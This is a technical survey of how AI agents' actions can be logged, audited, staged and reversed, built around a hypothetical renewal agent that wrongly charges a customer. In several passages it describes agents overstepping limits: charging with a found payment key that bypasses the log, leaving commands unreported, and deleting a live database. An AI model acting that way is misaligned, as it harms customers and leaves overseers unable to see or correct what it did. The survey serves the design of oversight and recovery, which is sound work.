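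| Typical added time | Up to 1.3 ms per action | 0.05 ms per event | 8.3 ms per call |

The times aren't directly comparable because Aegis's figure includes a network request and a safety check, while the Flight Recorder's covers only making the record. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports about 2.7 milliseconds for a system that also checks and records each action, but warns that its figures show the mechanism works without establishing that it is secure.

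Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers, and built PunkGo to keep one. PunkGo protects the owner against the agent, which can't edit old entries through it. In one test, Zhang changed a stored event directly in the database, and the proof against the original root failed. But anyone with full administrator access can stop PunkGo, change the database and rebuild the tree. An owner in a dispute with her bank could produce any history she liked, unless someone outside had kept an earlier root. PunkGo can export signed roots for outsiders to keep, but doesn't yet publish them.

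The Flight Recorder's published roots stop the company from altering old entries unnoticed. The company still holds the contents of the events and a master secret, from which it derives a separate decryption key for each event. The separate keys let it show an auditor some events without revealing the rest. If it loses the contents or refuses to hand over the keys, the roots prove only that a log existed.

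*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a hash chain in which each agent's entries are signed with a key assigned to that agent. It treats the model as untrusted and Aegis's own software as trusted. Nian and colleagues rank records by integrity in four levels (no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed) and put Aegis in the highest. Their ranking doesn't consider who holds the key. If the company controls the keys and no outsider has a copy of the last hash, the bank may have less reason to trust a signed log than an unsigned one whose root the company published.

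Aegis's published tests mostly concern its ability to block calls. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues assembled from documented techniques, such as database commands hidden in a tool's arguments. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, and all 6 were database queries containing an "or" condition. Aegis looks for 22 known patterns, so a perfect score on known attacks is weak evidence that it would block new ones, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The score also doesn't show that the record would survive tampering by the company.

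### Charges that never reach the log

Now suppose the agent finds a second payment key in a file and uses it to charge the customer another 1,200 dollars. The logger receives no record of this charge. The log still has four entries and ends in e2b6, the signatures are valid, and the root matches the published one. The log would be identical if the second charge had never happened, so no calculation on the log can show whether it did.

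None of the three designs guarantees a complete record of an agent's actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and Aegis doesn't cover calls made outside the software it monitors. Zhang claims completeness only for actions that an agent submits to PunkGo and that PunkGo accepts. Agents run commands themselves and report them afterwards, so a command that an agent doesn't report leaves no entry. By default, PunkGo also doesn't log actions it refuses for exceeding the agent's permissions. An investigator therefore couldn't see that the renewal agent had tried a forbidden charge before making a permitted one.

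The company can narrow the gap with mandatory mediation, which is Anderson's requirement that the monitor always run. If only the logging component holds a payment key, every charge must go through that component. This fails if another working key is accessible, as one was at PocketOS. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attesting the component that makes the calls, so that outsiders can at least check that it is running the published code.

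A record can also be lost after a call has passed through the right component. Shaw tested this with Oathpost, a service that decides whether each tool call may run and keeps a hash chain of its decisions. Oathpost saves each decision to disk before it answers, and gives no answer if the save fails.

Across 70 test runs with 155,946 requests, Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected parts of the system, and the chain still contained every decision that clients received. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Over five crashes, the chain lost seven decisions that clients had already received, but it still passed every check.

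This kind of loss also happens outside experiments. Shaw cites the developers of a language model gateway, who reported that their first audit queue silently lost data in production.

The safer design has drawbacks. Saving each decision took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. On the laptop Shaw used, one customer organisation could make about 58 decisions a second, which would be enough for 14 renewals a second. The bigger drawback is that the agent has to stop when the log is unavailable. By default, Oathpost instead lets calls run without a decision, and the client software saves a note that this happened. A company that wants no unrecorded charges has to change this setting.

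Shaw assumes that the company is honest and that every call goes through Oathpost. The tests also didn't include power failures.

### Comparing the log with the payment provider's records

The payment provider keeps its own list of charges, which the company can't edit. If the provider and the company both record the same identifier for each charge, an auditor can match their lists.

| Charge | Agent's log | Payment provider | Likely explanation |
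|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 dollars | 1,200 dollars | The entry is correct |
| B | No entry | 1,200 dollars | The charge bypassed the logger, or the log lost it |
| C | 1,200 dollars | No charge | The monitor allowed the charge, but it never went through |
| D | 1,200 dollars | 1,400 dollars | The entry is wrong |

If $L$ is the set of charges in the log and $P$ is the set in the provider's records, the log's completeness for charges is

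$$\frac{|L \cap P|}{|P|}$$

*Mandato* (2026) describes a plan to test its own logging system with a similar measure while deliberately causing failures. The target is 100%, and any gap counts as a defect.

Charge C is not necessarily a sign of fraud. In Shaw's tests, Oathpost recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. By then, a cautious client would already have refused the call. An auditor who treats every recorded permission as a completed action would therefore count charges that never happened.

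Matching works best if the agent has its own payment credential. If clerks use the same credential, a charge like B could be a clerk's. Matching also finds a missing entry only after the money has moved, and it depends on an independent record, which many actions don't leave. When the agent reads a customer's file, the only other evidence may be the company's own database log, and the company could edit that too.

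### Entries that were false from the start

A signature identifies who made an entry but doesn't show that the entry is true. PunkGo records what agents claim to have done. When an agent reports running a command, PunkGo checks that the hashes of the command's input and output have the right format, but not that they match any real data. Having the logger make the call itself and record the service's response would be safer, though that response can also be wrong or fail to arrive.

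If an intruder takes over the whole machine, no logger running on it can guarantee that new entries are true. Roots published before the break-in still protect the older entries.

Attackers can also falsify provenance when a monitor reads it from untrusted text. Kekatos and colleagues closed this gap in their tests by relying only on the agent's own lookups.

### Recovering authorship without logs

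Sometimes there is no log to check, for example because someone copied an agent's output into a report and the company later lost the trace. Implicit execution tracing, which hides a keyed pattern in each agent's choice of words, can then partly recover which agent wrote what. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other methods.

It was 82% to 87% accurate on tokens, only a little better than two existing watermarking methods, which were 74% to 84% accurate. Language models that guessed the author without a hidden pattern were right at most about a third of the time.

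Finding out which agent caused a failure was much harder. With the agents' names removed from the transcripts, the method led to the right agent in just under a quarter of cases at best, compared with 33% to 54% with the names left in. Without the method, correct answers were even rarer, presumably because the transcripts no longer contained any names to give. The method led to the step that caused the failure in only 4% to 15% of cases.

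The company has to set this up in advance, because the pattern is added as the agent writes. The auditor also needs a complete and truthful list of keys. Heavy rewriting gradually destroys the pattern. Nian, Cao and colleagues didn't test whether someone could forge an agent's pattern to shift blame onto that agent.

Even with perfect accuracy, the method couldn't replace a log. It might show that the sub-agent wrote the renewal email, but not whether anyone approved the charge or how much money moved, because a tool call may leave no trace in the final text.

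## Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Suppose the payment provider's records confirm the trace, and the agent did renew a subscription the customer had cancelled. The company can restore her old plan, refund the 1,200 dollars and apologise for the email, but only restoring the plan puts things back as they were.

An action is reversible if someone entitled to do so can restore the earlier state in full. It is compensable if nobody can undo it but a further action, such as a refund, can offset its effects. It is irreversible if nobody can undo it or adequately offset its effects. The same tool can belong to different classes at different times, so labeling each tool once is not enough.

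Take a tool that adds a customer to a mailing list. If she wasn't on the list, removing her restores the earlier state. If she was already on it, the call changed nothing, and removing her would create a new error. A definition from research on automated planning, by Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, captures this. An action $a$ is reversible relative to a set of states $S$ if some sequence of further actions $\pi$ satisfies

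$$\pi(a(s)) = s \quad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ in which } a \text{ can run}$$

Adding the customer is reversible relative to the states in which she isn't on the list, but not relative to all states. The sequence $\pi$ must also be the same for every state in $S$. So "change the plan to annual" isn't reversible in this sense if some customers had a monthly plan and others a quarterly one, because no single call restores both. The company can choose the right call only if it has recorded each customer's old plan.

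Closing a browser tab can be reversible or irreversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this by trying to recover unsaved drafts. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers, and text that the page had saved locally came back in all three. The browsers ran under different test conditions, so the difference in results may not be due entirely to the browsers.

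### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full before the action. The person or program acting must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The PocketOS deletion failed the second requirement. The data had been copied, but the founder couldn't restore it himself and had to wait for Railway. A perfect trace of the renewal could likewise show the customer's old plan without giving anyone the right to restore it.

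From these requirements, Waghmare and Sufi build five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | The agent acts alone |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | The agent acts, then notifies someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, knowable cost | The agent asks, or stays within a budget approved in advance |
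| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access and credentials | The agent asks every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate the effect | The agent never acts alone |

A call's worst effect determines its class, and a call that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. A company can lower a call to R1 by saving a copy of the earlier state, but its software has to confirm the copy before the call runs. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

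By these rules, the four calls in the renewal would probably fall as follows.

| Call | Class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Read record | R0 | A reading tool that also writes its output to a file |
| Change plan | R1, if the company recorded the old plan and the agent can set it again | R3 if the company no longer sells the old plan and a manager has to reinstate it |
| Charge card | R2, because a refund returns the money at a known cost | A higher class if the charge causes losses that nobody can limit |
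| Send email | R4, because the customer has received it | A lower class only while the message is still in the company's own queue |

The plan change is harder to classify than it looks, because the billing system may automatically notify the customer, which would inform an outsider of the change. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such incidental notifications and classify the call by whether the plan itself is recoverable, but they acknowledge that a stricter reader would choose a higher class.

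These classes don't measure how much harm an action does. A routine confirmation email is almost harmless but is classed as R4, so the suggested policy would require a person to authorise every one. Wrongly charging a thousand customers is serious but is classed as R2. A company would therefore want to consider severity as well, as Waghmare and Sufi recommend.

### The agent's memory and the state of the world

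*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) considers what happens when a user changes her mind while the agent is working. It separates the agent's memory from the state of the world. Software can always return the memory to an earlier point by deleting the later text from the model's context, but how far the world can be restored depends on the actions the agent has taken. If the employee writes "make it monthly" after the charge, software can remove the annual plan from the agent's context, but the customer has still paid 1,200 dollars.

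Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: those that leave the world unchanged, reversible ones, compensable ones and irreversible ones. The cost of adapting to a new instruction is

$$\text{cost} = C_{\text{compensation}} + C_{\text{wasted work}}$$

Once the agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instruction, no planning method can avoid the first term. If the conflicting action was irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the instruction. This follows directly from the definitions. In practice, it means that a better model can't make an action easier to compensate for after the fact, but a payment service with a refund function can.

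They also define a reversibility ratio for a task $T$ with the set of tools $\mathcal{A}_T$:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of tools that are reversible or leave the world unchanged}}{|\mathcal{A}_T|}$$

For the renewal, $\rho$ is 2/4, or 0.5. Zhai and colleagues infer that, on average, at least $(1-\rho)n$ of the actions in a run of $n$ will have unavoidable costs. That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent that reads twenty records and sends one email has the same $\rho$ as one that reads one record and sends twenty emails.

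The researchers tested their method on an agent based on DeepSeek-V3, which used simulated tools to plan events, arrange travel and publish reports. Partway through, the agent received a contradictory instruction. The method undoes or compensates for actions from the earliest conflict onwards. A second model scored the results from 1 to 5. When every tool was reversible, the agent using this method scored 0.19 points below one that had known the final instruction from the start. With fewer reversible tools, the gap was 0.44 to 0.77 points.

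This supports the claim that reversibility limits how well an agent can adapt. It is weaker evidence that compensating helps, because at the two lowest ratios, an agent that continued under the new instruction without compensating scored at least as well as the researchers' method.

The two classifications disagree about half of the renewal, the email and the payment. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, and a settled payment as irreversible. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, the email is in the highest class and a refundable charge can be compensable.

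No single category seems right for every email or payment. A correction is enough if an email gave the wrong renewal date, but not if it contained another customer's medical details. A company can refund a settled payment it received, but if its agent paid a stranger, getting the money back would depend on the stranger's cooperation.

### POLAR's graded score

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a score from 0 to 1 instead of fixed classes. For each tool that changes something, a person records in advance which other tools can undo the change and under what conditions. Before a call to such a tool runs, POLAR searches these records for a sequence $\pi$ that would undo it, and scores each step $u$.

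| How the effect could be undone | Score $\phi(u)$ |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly undoes it | $w$ |
| It is undoable under a stated condition | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it, with some loss | $w\,(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$ |
| It uses up something irreplaceable, or reaches the outside world | 0 |

Here $w$ is the author's confidence in the note and $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the size of the loss. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

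$$\phi_{\text{POLAR}}(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose the author is certain that the agent can restore the old plan, is 95% confident in the refund, and sets the refund's loss at 10%. The plan change scores 1 and the charge scores $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$, so both pass. The email scores 0, so POLAR blocks it.

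In practice the score behaves much like a class, although it looks more precise. The 979 sequences that POLAR approved in one set of runs had only four different scores: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. Multiplying confidence by loss also makes the score harder to interpret. A score of 0.855 could mean a fairly reliable refund with a small fee, or a full refund that the author is less sure about.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench with six models and three kinds of business. POLAR raised the average task score, which runs from 0 to 1, in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. On retail tasks, five of the six models scored lower with POLAR, and one of them fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

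The retail losses make sense because the calls POLAR blocked most often there were returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which customers may legitimately request.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues also ran a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so this version refused nearly every change. It still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same series of tests. A rule that stopped a weak agent from changing anything might have done as well. The task score doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody ran the undo sequences to see whether they worked.

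### MCP's hints

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can attach four hints to each tool, indicating whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether it interacts with outside systems. By default, a tool without hints is treated as destructive, unsafe to repeat and able to interact with outside systems. The hints don't restrict what a tool can do, and the protocol requires applications to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

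The Model Context Protocol documentation contrasts destructive updates with additive ones, which is different from whether an action can be reversed. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so a developer could honestly mark the email tool as non-destructive, even though the email can't be unsent. A tool that overwrites a file is destructive even if the company keeps every old version. None of the hints indicates whether an action can be compensated for, by a refund or otherwise.

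Few servers provide much information this way. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints on 98,291 tools in July 2026. The destructive hint is meaningful only for tools that aren't read-only, and 12.9% of all the tools had one that applied. Only 3.1% declared a destructive operation. Applications also rarely use the hint. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, found that it had no effect on approval in 39 of 41 open-source applications and development kits.

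### How 536 tools were classified

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, with AI assistance, and gave each a draft class. They put 62.1% in R0 and 21.5% in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half were R4. These are shares of tools, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actual calls were irreversible.

The server's own hints also implied a class for 481 of the tools. This class differed from the registry's for 118 of them: it was higher for 85 and lower for 33. Some differences were inevitable because no combination of hints translates into R2. If a company required approval for R2 and above, relying on the hints would skip approval for 20 tools that need it according to the registry, and require it for 41 that don't.

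Sufi then reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the registry for 75 of the 148, or about 51%. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody had established the correct classes. It doesn't measure independent agreement either, because Sufi is an author of the study and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. The AI got at least one proposal wrong because it overlooked an option to save output to a file.

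The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, although those classes are rare in the registry. The breakdown by class is more informative than the total.

| Registry class | Rated | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

Weighting these results by each class's share of the registry would raise the match to about 74%. More importantly, the two sets of ratings mostly agree on which tools do nothing and which are irreversible, but mostly disagree about the rest. The review moved 30 of the 31 "restorable" tools to a higher class. That is a problem for the suggested policy, which lets an agent make only R1 changes without asking.

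### What the classes would have blocked

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their software to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from AgentDojo and τ²-bench. The software requires approval for calls rated R2 or higher. It also tracks the session, so once the agent has read data, any call that could send data out counts as R4 unless the company has approved the destination.

In 47 runs an attack had succeeded, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action responsible.

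| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions only | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with session tracking | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The classes with session tracking covered 11 more attacks than the simple rule about changes, but required nine more approval requests. All 11 were covered because the classes treated a web page visit as a way for data to leave. When the researchers counted such visits as ordinary reading, coverage fell back to 18 attacks. The improvement therefore came more from session tracking than from the distinction between reversible and irreversible changes.

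The classes didn't reduce the number of approval requests either. Both rules led to about 1.6 requests per harmless run, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that succeeded would have finished without one under the new software. Almost every change on these benchmarks was R2 or higher, so sorting changes by reversibility did little to let agents make them freely. The recordings also can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

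### Messages, secrets and refunds

Deleting a public message removes the company's copy, but readers still know what it said. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class the message as irreversible even if the website has a delete button. Trofimov and Novikov use the term "phantom compensation" for a similar case, in which a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it but cannot reverse what the supplier did.

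A company can make only some leaked secrets worthless. It can cancel a leaked payment key, which prevents further charges but doesn't undo any already made. If the agent leaks a customer's home address, there is nothing to cancel. Both leaks are irreversible, but that label leaves out how much more a quick response helps with the payment key.

Refunds may not cover the full loss. If a mistaken charge of 1,200 dollars overdraws a customer's account, refunding it doesn't repay her bank's overdraft fee. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700. It can cancel the hotel, but it can't recover the 900 euros because the flight is non-refundable.

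A refund can cause a new error. Suppose the connection drops during the charge and the agent issues a refund to be safe. If the charge never went through, the company has given away 1,200 dollars. Trofimov and Novikov recommend checking whether the charge went through before issuing a refund, or using a refund function that makes this check.

They also object to ranking actions on a single scale of reversibility. Deleting a record twice has the same result as deleting it once, but it matters whether the deletion comes before or after another change. Additions to a balance give the same total in any order, but making the same 10-dollar addition twice is a mistake. A company that knows an action is compensable still doesn't know whether the agent can safely retry it.

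### Merges and tables

Git stores successive versions of a software project's files, but its usual undo command does not always fully reverse an agent's changes. Waghmare and Sufi tested six database and Git tools in 16 scenarios. The command fully reversed an ordinary commit, which is a saved version. But when the agent committed during an unfinished merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files and lost the markers of the pending merge, even though the registry had classed commits as restorable.

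*How to revert a faulty merge* (Torvalds and Hamano, 2008) explains that reverting a finished merge removes its changes from the files, but Git's history still records the two branches as joined. If developers then fix the faulty branch and merge it again, Git leaves out the original changes because it treats them as already merged. To include those changes, developers have to revert the revert before merging again. Comparing the files before the merge and after the revert would not show that the history had changed, so a record of the earlier state has to include the history as well as the files.

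Undoing a database change can also leave traces. In SQLite, dropping a table that the agent created by mistake normally restores the earlier state, but if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remains. The leftover table is probably harmless, and Waghmare and Sufi use it to illustrate the difference between restoring a state and accepting a close substitute.

Dropping a table that already held data is much more serious. Restoring it depends on whether someone made a copy beforehand and who is allowed to write it back. Even a changed row can be hard to restore. In the experiments, SQLite's rollback command had no effect once the database had committed an update, and the old data could be restored only from values saved in advance.

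### When the old state erases later work

All of these tests check whether the earlier state was restored. But a colleague may have changed the same file since the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit on four versions of a text file and got the same results for each version.

| What the colleague did | Restore the old copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
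|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| Edited another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | No change; a person must decide | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| Edited the same line | Colleague's work lost | No change; a person must decide | No change; a person must decide |

The same thing happened in Git and SQLite. In SQLite, a colleague added a row to the agent's table. Dropping the table then restored the database to exactly its original state, but deleted the colleague's row. In Git, a colleague committed work after the agent's mistaken commit, so undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's work and left the mistake in place. These experiments were small and made changes one after another, so they show that such losses can occur but not how often, and they didn't test people and agents writing at the same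 time.

Dropping the table counts as a perfect reversal under Faber and colleagues' definition, because the original state $s$ came back. The three requirements for restoration don't rule it out either, since the colleague isn't an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi treat the preservation of later work as a separate test, which seems right. If $b$ is the colleague's change, restoring the old copy gives $s$, but the company wants $b(s)$, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted.

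Software can often work out $b(s)$ when the two changes are independent, such as edits to separate paragraphs. When they overlap, the colleague may have been correcting the agent's text or building on it, and someone has to ask her what she would otherwise have written, because the file doesn't show it.

The company faces the same choice with the mistaken renewal. If an employee has since moved the customer to a larger plan at her request, restoring the old monthly plan would cancel a change she wanted. A safer undo would first check that the customer still has the plan the agent set. If she doesn't, it would leave her current plan in place and alert a person. Waghmare and Sufi's conditional database update worked this way. When someone had changed the same row after the agent, the update matched no row and left the newer value in place.

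## How systems delay, undo and compensate for actions

Most of the work of undoing an agent's action has to be done before the agent acts. Engineers developed four techniques for this preparation long before AI agents existed.

| Technique | In the renewal | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot: copy the state before acting | Save the customer's subscription record and write it back if the renewal was a mistake | Recall the email or return the money |
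| Staging: hold effects back until a person or program has checked and released them | Keep the email in the company's own queue until the charge has gone through | Give the agent the result of a call that hasn't run yet |
| Saga: pair each step with a compensating step, and run those in reverse order after a failure | Refund the 1,200 dollars, then restore the old plan | Compensate for a step that has no adequate counterpart |
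| Idempotency key: attach an identifier to a request so that the service acts on it only once | Retry the charge with the same key after a dropped connection | Work with a service that ignores keys |

### Snapshots and output that has already left

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the agent's progress, so that a run can continue after a crash. Suppose the renewal agent changes the plan, saves a checkpoint, charges the card and then crashes. When the framework restores the checkpoint, the agent's memory no longer includes the charge, so it charges the card again.

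*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring a checkpoint brings back the agent's memory but doesn't reverse an email, a booking or a change at another company's service. Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers call this the output commit problem. The usual solution is a form of staging, in which output is held back until it is certain that the system won't need to return to an earlier point.

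### Why a backup is not an undo

Companies usually make backups on a schedule to protect against disasters such as a failed disk. When an agent makes a mistake, the latest backup may be old or incomplete. PocketOS's founder, for example, first had to use a three-month-old copy.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal website in about ten minutes, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault") (Antipov, 2026), which relies on the developer's own Reddit post. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, to run a comparison, and named the live database as the scratch copy. Prisma empties the scratch copy before using it, so it reset all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from outdated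 files. Two tables disappeared completely because those files didn't include them.

The agent itself reported the damage, but the backups restored only part of the data. The developer recovered more from other sources but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. A snapshot taken just before the command would have contained everything, but something would first have had to recognise the command as dangerous. The command was meant to compare two structures, so a rule that looked only for deletions might have missed it.

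In October 2026, the edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, was lost a few weeks before its premiere on 22 November. The cause is in dispute. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, blamed an AI agent that had access to the production company's server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, denied this (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*) and blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*).

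This may therefore not have been an AI incident. Whoever deleted the files, the producers' backup didn't work when they needed it. The raw footage presumably survived, but it doesn't include the editors' work, so the producers have to edit the whole season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027.

### Cordon's commit condition

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies staging to a whole task. Tether also runs commands in a temporary layer, but it decides after each command, while Cordon waits to judge the task's changes together.

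Cordon intercepts each tool call. If the call changes a file, Cordon makes the change in a shadow copy, which the agent can read but nobody else sees. If the call would send something out, such as a message or a network request, Cordon puts it in an outbox. It also records which results each change or message was derived from. Cordon may then commit the task $T$ only under this condition:

$$\mathrm{commit}(T) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{valid}(T, C_t) \,\wedge\, \mathrm{staged}(E) \,\wedge\, \mathrm{recoverable}(W, D)$$

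The task as a whole must satisfy the current rules $C_t$, which combine the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. Every outside effect in the set $E$ must still be in the outbox, and Cordon must still be able to restore every file affected by the task's writes $W$ and deletions $D$. If the task fails the check, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the messages.

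Judging a task as a whole can reveal problems that no single call shows. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each step is routine, but Cordon can block the message because its records show that the summary came from text containing a secret, even if the summary omits the key.

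For the renewal, the outbox would probably hold the plan change as well as the charge and the email, because Cordon's shadow copies cover files and not another system's database. An employee could then review all three before any took effect. But the agent couldn't put a payment reference in the email, because there would be no payment yet. Once Cordon starts releasing effects, it can't guarantee that they all succeed. If the charge goes through and the email doesn't, Cordon can only record the failure and leave the repair to compensation.

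Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Nine common types of defence, each tried on five workflows, together stopped the harmful action in 14 and detected it only afterwards in another 5. Cordon stopped it in all 45. However, the researchers built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once, which makes the result less impressive.

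On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. They scored 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% in both cases on Terminal-Bench. When the user approved everything, the 45 risky workflows needed 45 approvals and took 31.4 seconds on average instead of 25.6.

The researchers also ran 15 trials in which an agent's step went wrong and the system had to undo it, and compared Cordon with standard Git commands.

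| Method | Differences left behind (median) | Work could resume | Rollback alone | Failed step, rollback and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 | 4 ms | 179 ms |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 | 11 ms | 100 ms |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 | 12 ms | 100 ms |
| Git reset and clean | 0 | 12 of 15 | 22 ms | 111 ms |

Git's restore and reset commands left untracked files behind. Adding a clean-up step removed those files but didn't restore changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback is fast because it does the bookkeeping before anything fails, but this makes the whole sequence 70 or 80 milliseconds longer than with Git. That delay hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for each model response.

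### Atomix's rule for releasing effects

A system that stages effects must decide when it is safe to release them. Suppose a support agent is cancelling a customer's subscription while a renewal agent is renewing it. If the renewal email goes out before the cancellation finishes, the customer gets a message about a subscription she no longer has.

Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix to make effects wait for earlier work on the same resource. Atomix groups an agent's related calls into a transaction $T$ and gives it a number, $e(T)$, that shows its place in the order. For each resource $r$, such as a customer's account, it keeps a counter called the frontier. The software that coordinates the agents may raise this counter to $e$ only after every transaction with a lower number that uses $r$ has finished or been cancelled. A transaction may commit only when

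$$\mathrm{frontier}(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}(T)$$

where $\mathcal{R}(T)$ is the set of resources that $T$ has read or might change. Atomix first closes this set, so the agent can't add another resource while the transaction is waiting.

If the cancellation is number 7 and the renewal is number 8, the renewal email stays in the queue until the frontier for account 4417 reaches 8. If the cancellation goes through, the renewal agent was working from an outdated record, so Atomix aborts the renewal and discards the email. If the support agent gives up on the cancellation, the email can go out. Atomix can't stop the email if the customer cancelled by phone and nobody recorded it, because there is no earlier transaction to wait for.

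Atomix immediately runs actions that it can reverse or refund, so the agent gets a real result, and compensates for them if the transaction later aborts. It delays emails and other irreversible actions, and returns only a notice that they are queued. The agent could therefore put a real payment reference in the renewal email, but if the transaction aborts, the customer might briefly see a charge before Atomix refunds it.

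To test the queue, Mohammadi and colleagues created 500 cases in which an email shouldn't go out, for example because something else in the task had failed, timed out or become outdated.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure (saga) | 400 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classified | 300 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
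| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. The saga did badly because it acts only after an email has been sent. Two other methods matched Atomix's zero, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code for the email tool, while Atomix needed 17. The 300 emails in the middle row show how much the result depends on how the developer classifies each tool.

Holding emails back matters less for finishing tasks. In a test with GPT-4.1 on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, where 30% of calls failed, Atomix completed 17 tasks without leftover effects, replaying from checkpoints completed 16, and the other methods completed two at most. The one-task difference is not meaningful, so the reason to prefer Atomix over checkpoints is that it holds emails back.

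Atomix releases irreversible effects one at a time. If a renewal sends one email to the customer and another to her accountant, the second can fail after the first has been sent. Atomix then reports which one was sent. It runs in a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that it prevents every duplicate after a crash.

### Compensating in reverse order

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the saga in 1987 for database jobs that take too long to lock the data until they finish. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt it to groups of AI agents. A job consists of steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$, each with a compensating step $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails, the system runs

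$$C_{j-1},\ C_{j-2},\ \dots,\ C_1$$

For the renewal, $T_1$ changes the plan, $T_2$ charges the card and $T_3$ sends the email. If the email fails, the system refunds the charge and then restores the old plan. Undoing the steps in reverse order helps when later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, the billing system might reject a refund for a plan the customer no longer has. Putting the email last also makes sense, because the system can compensate for every step before it.

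Developers have to write the compensating steps in both Chang and Geng's system and Atomix. In Chang and Geng's main example, agents book flights, hotels and trains for a trip to Germany, and the developers define in advance how to cancel each type of booking. The system saves the details needed to cancel, such as confirmation numbers and deadlines. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones and has the agents revise the plan.

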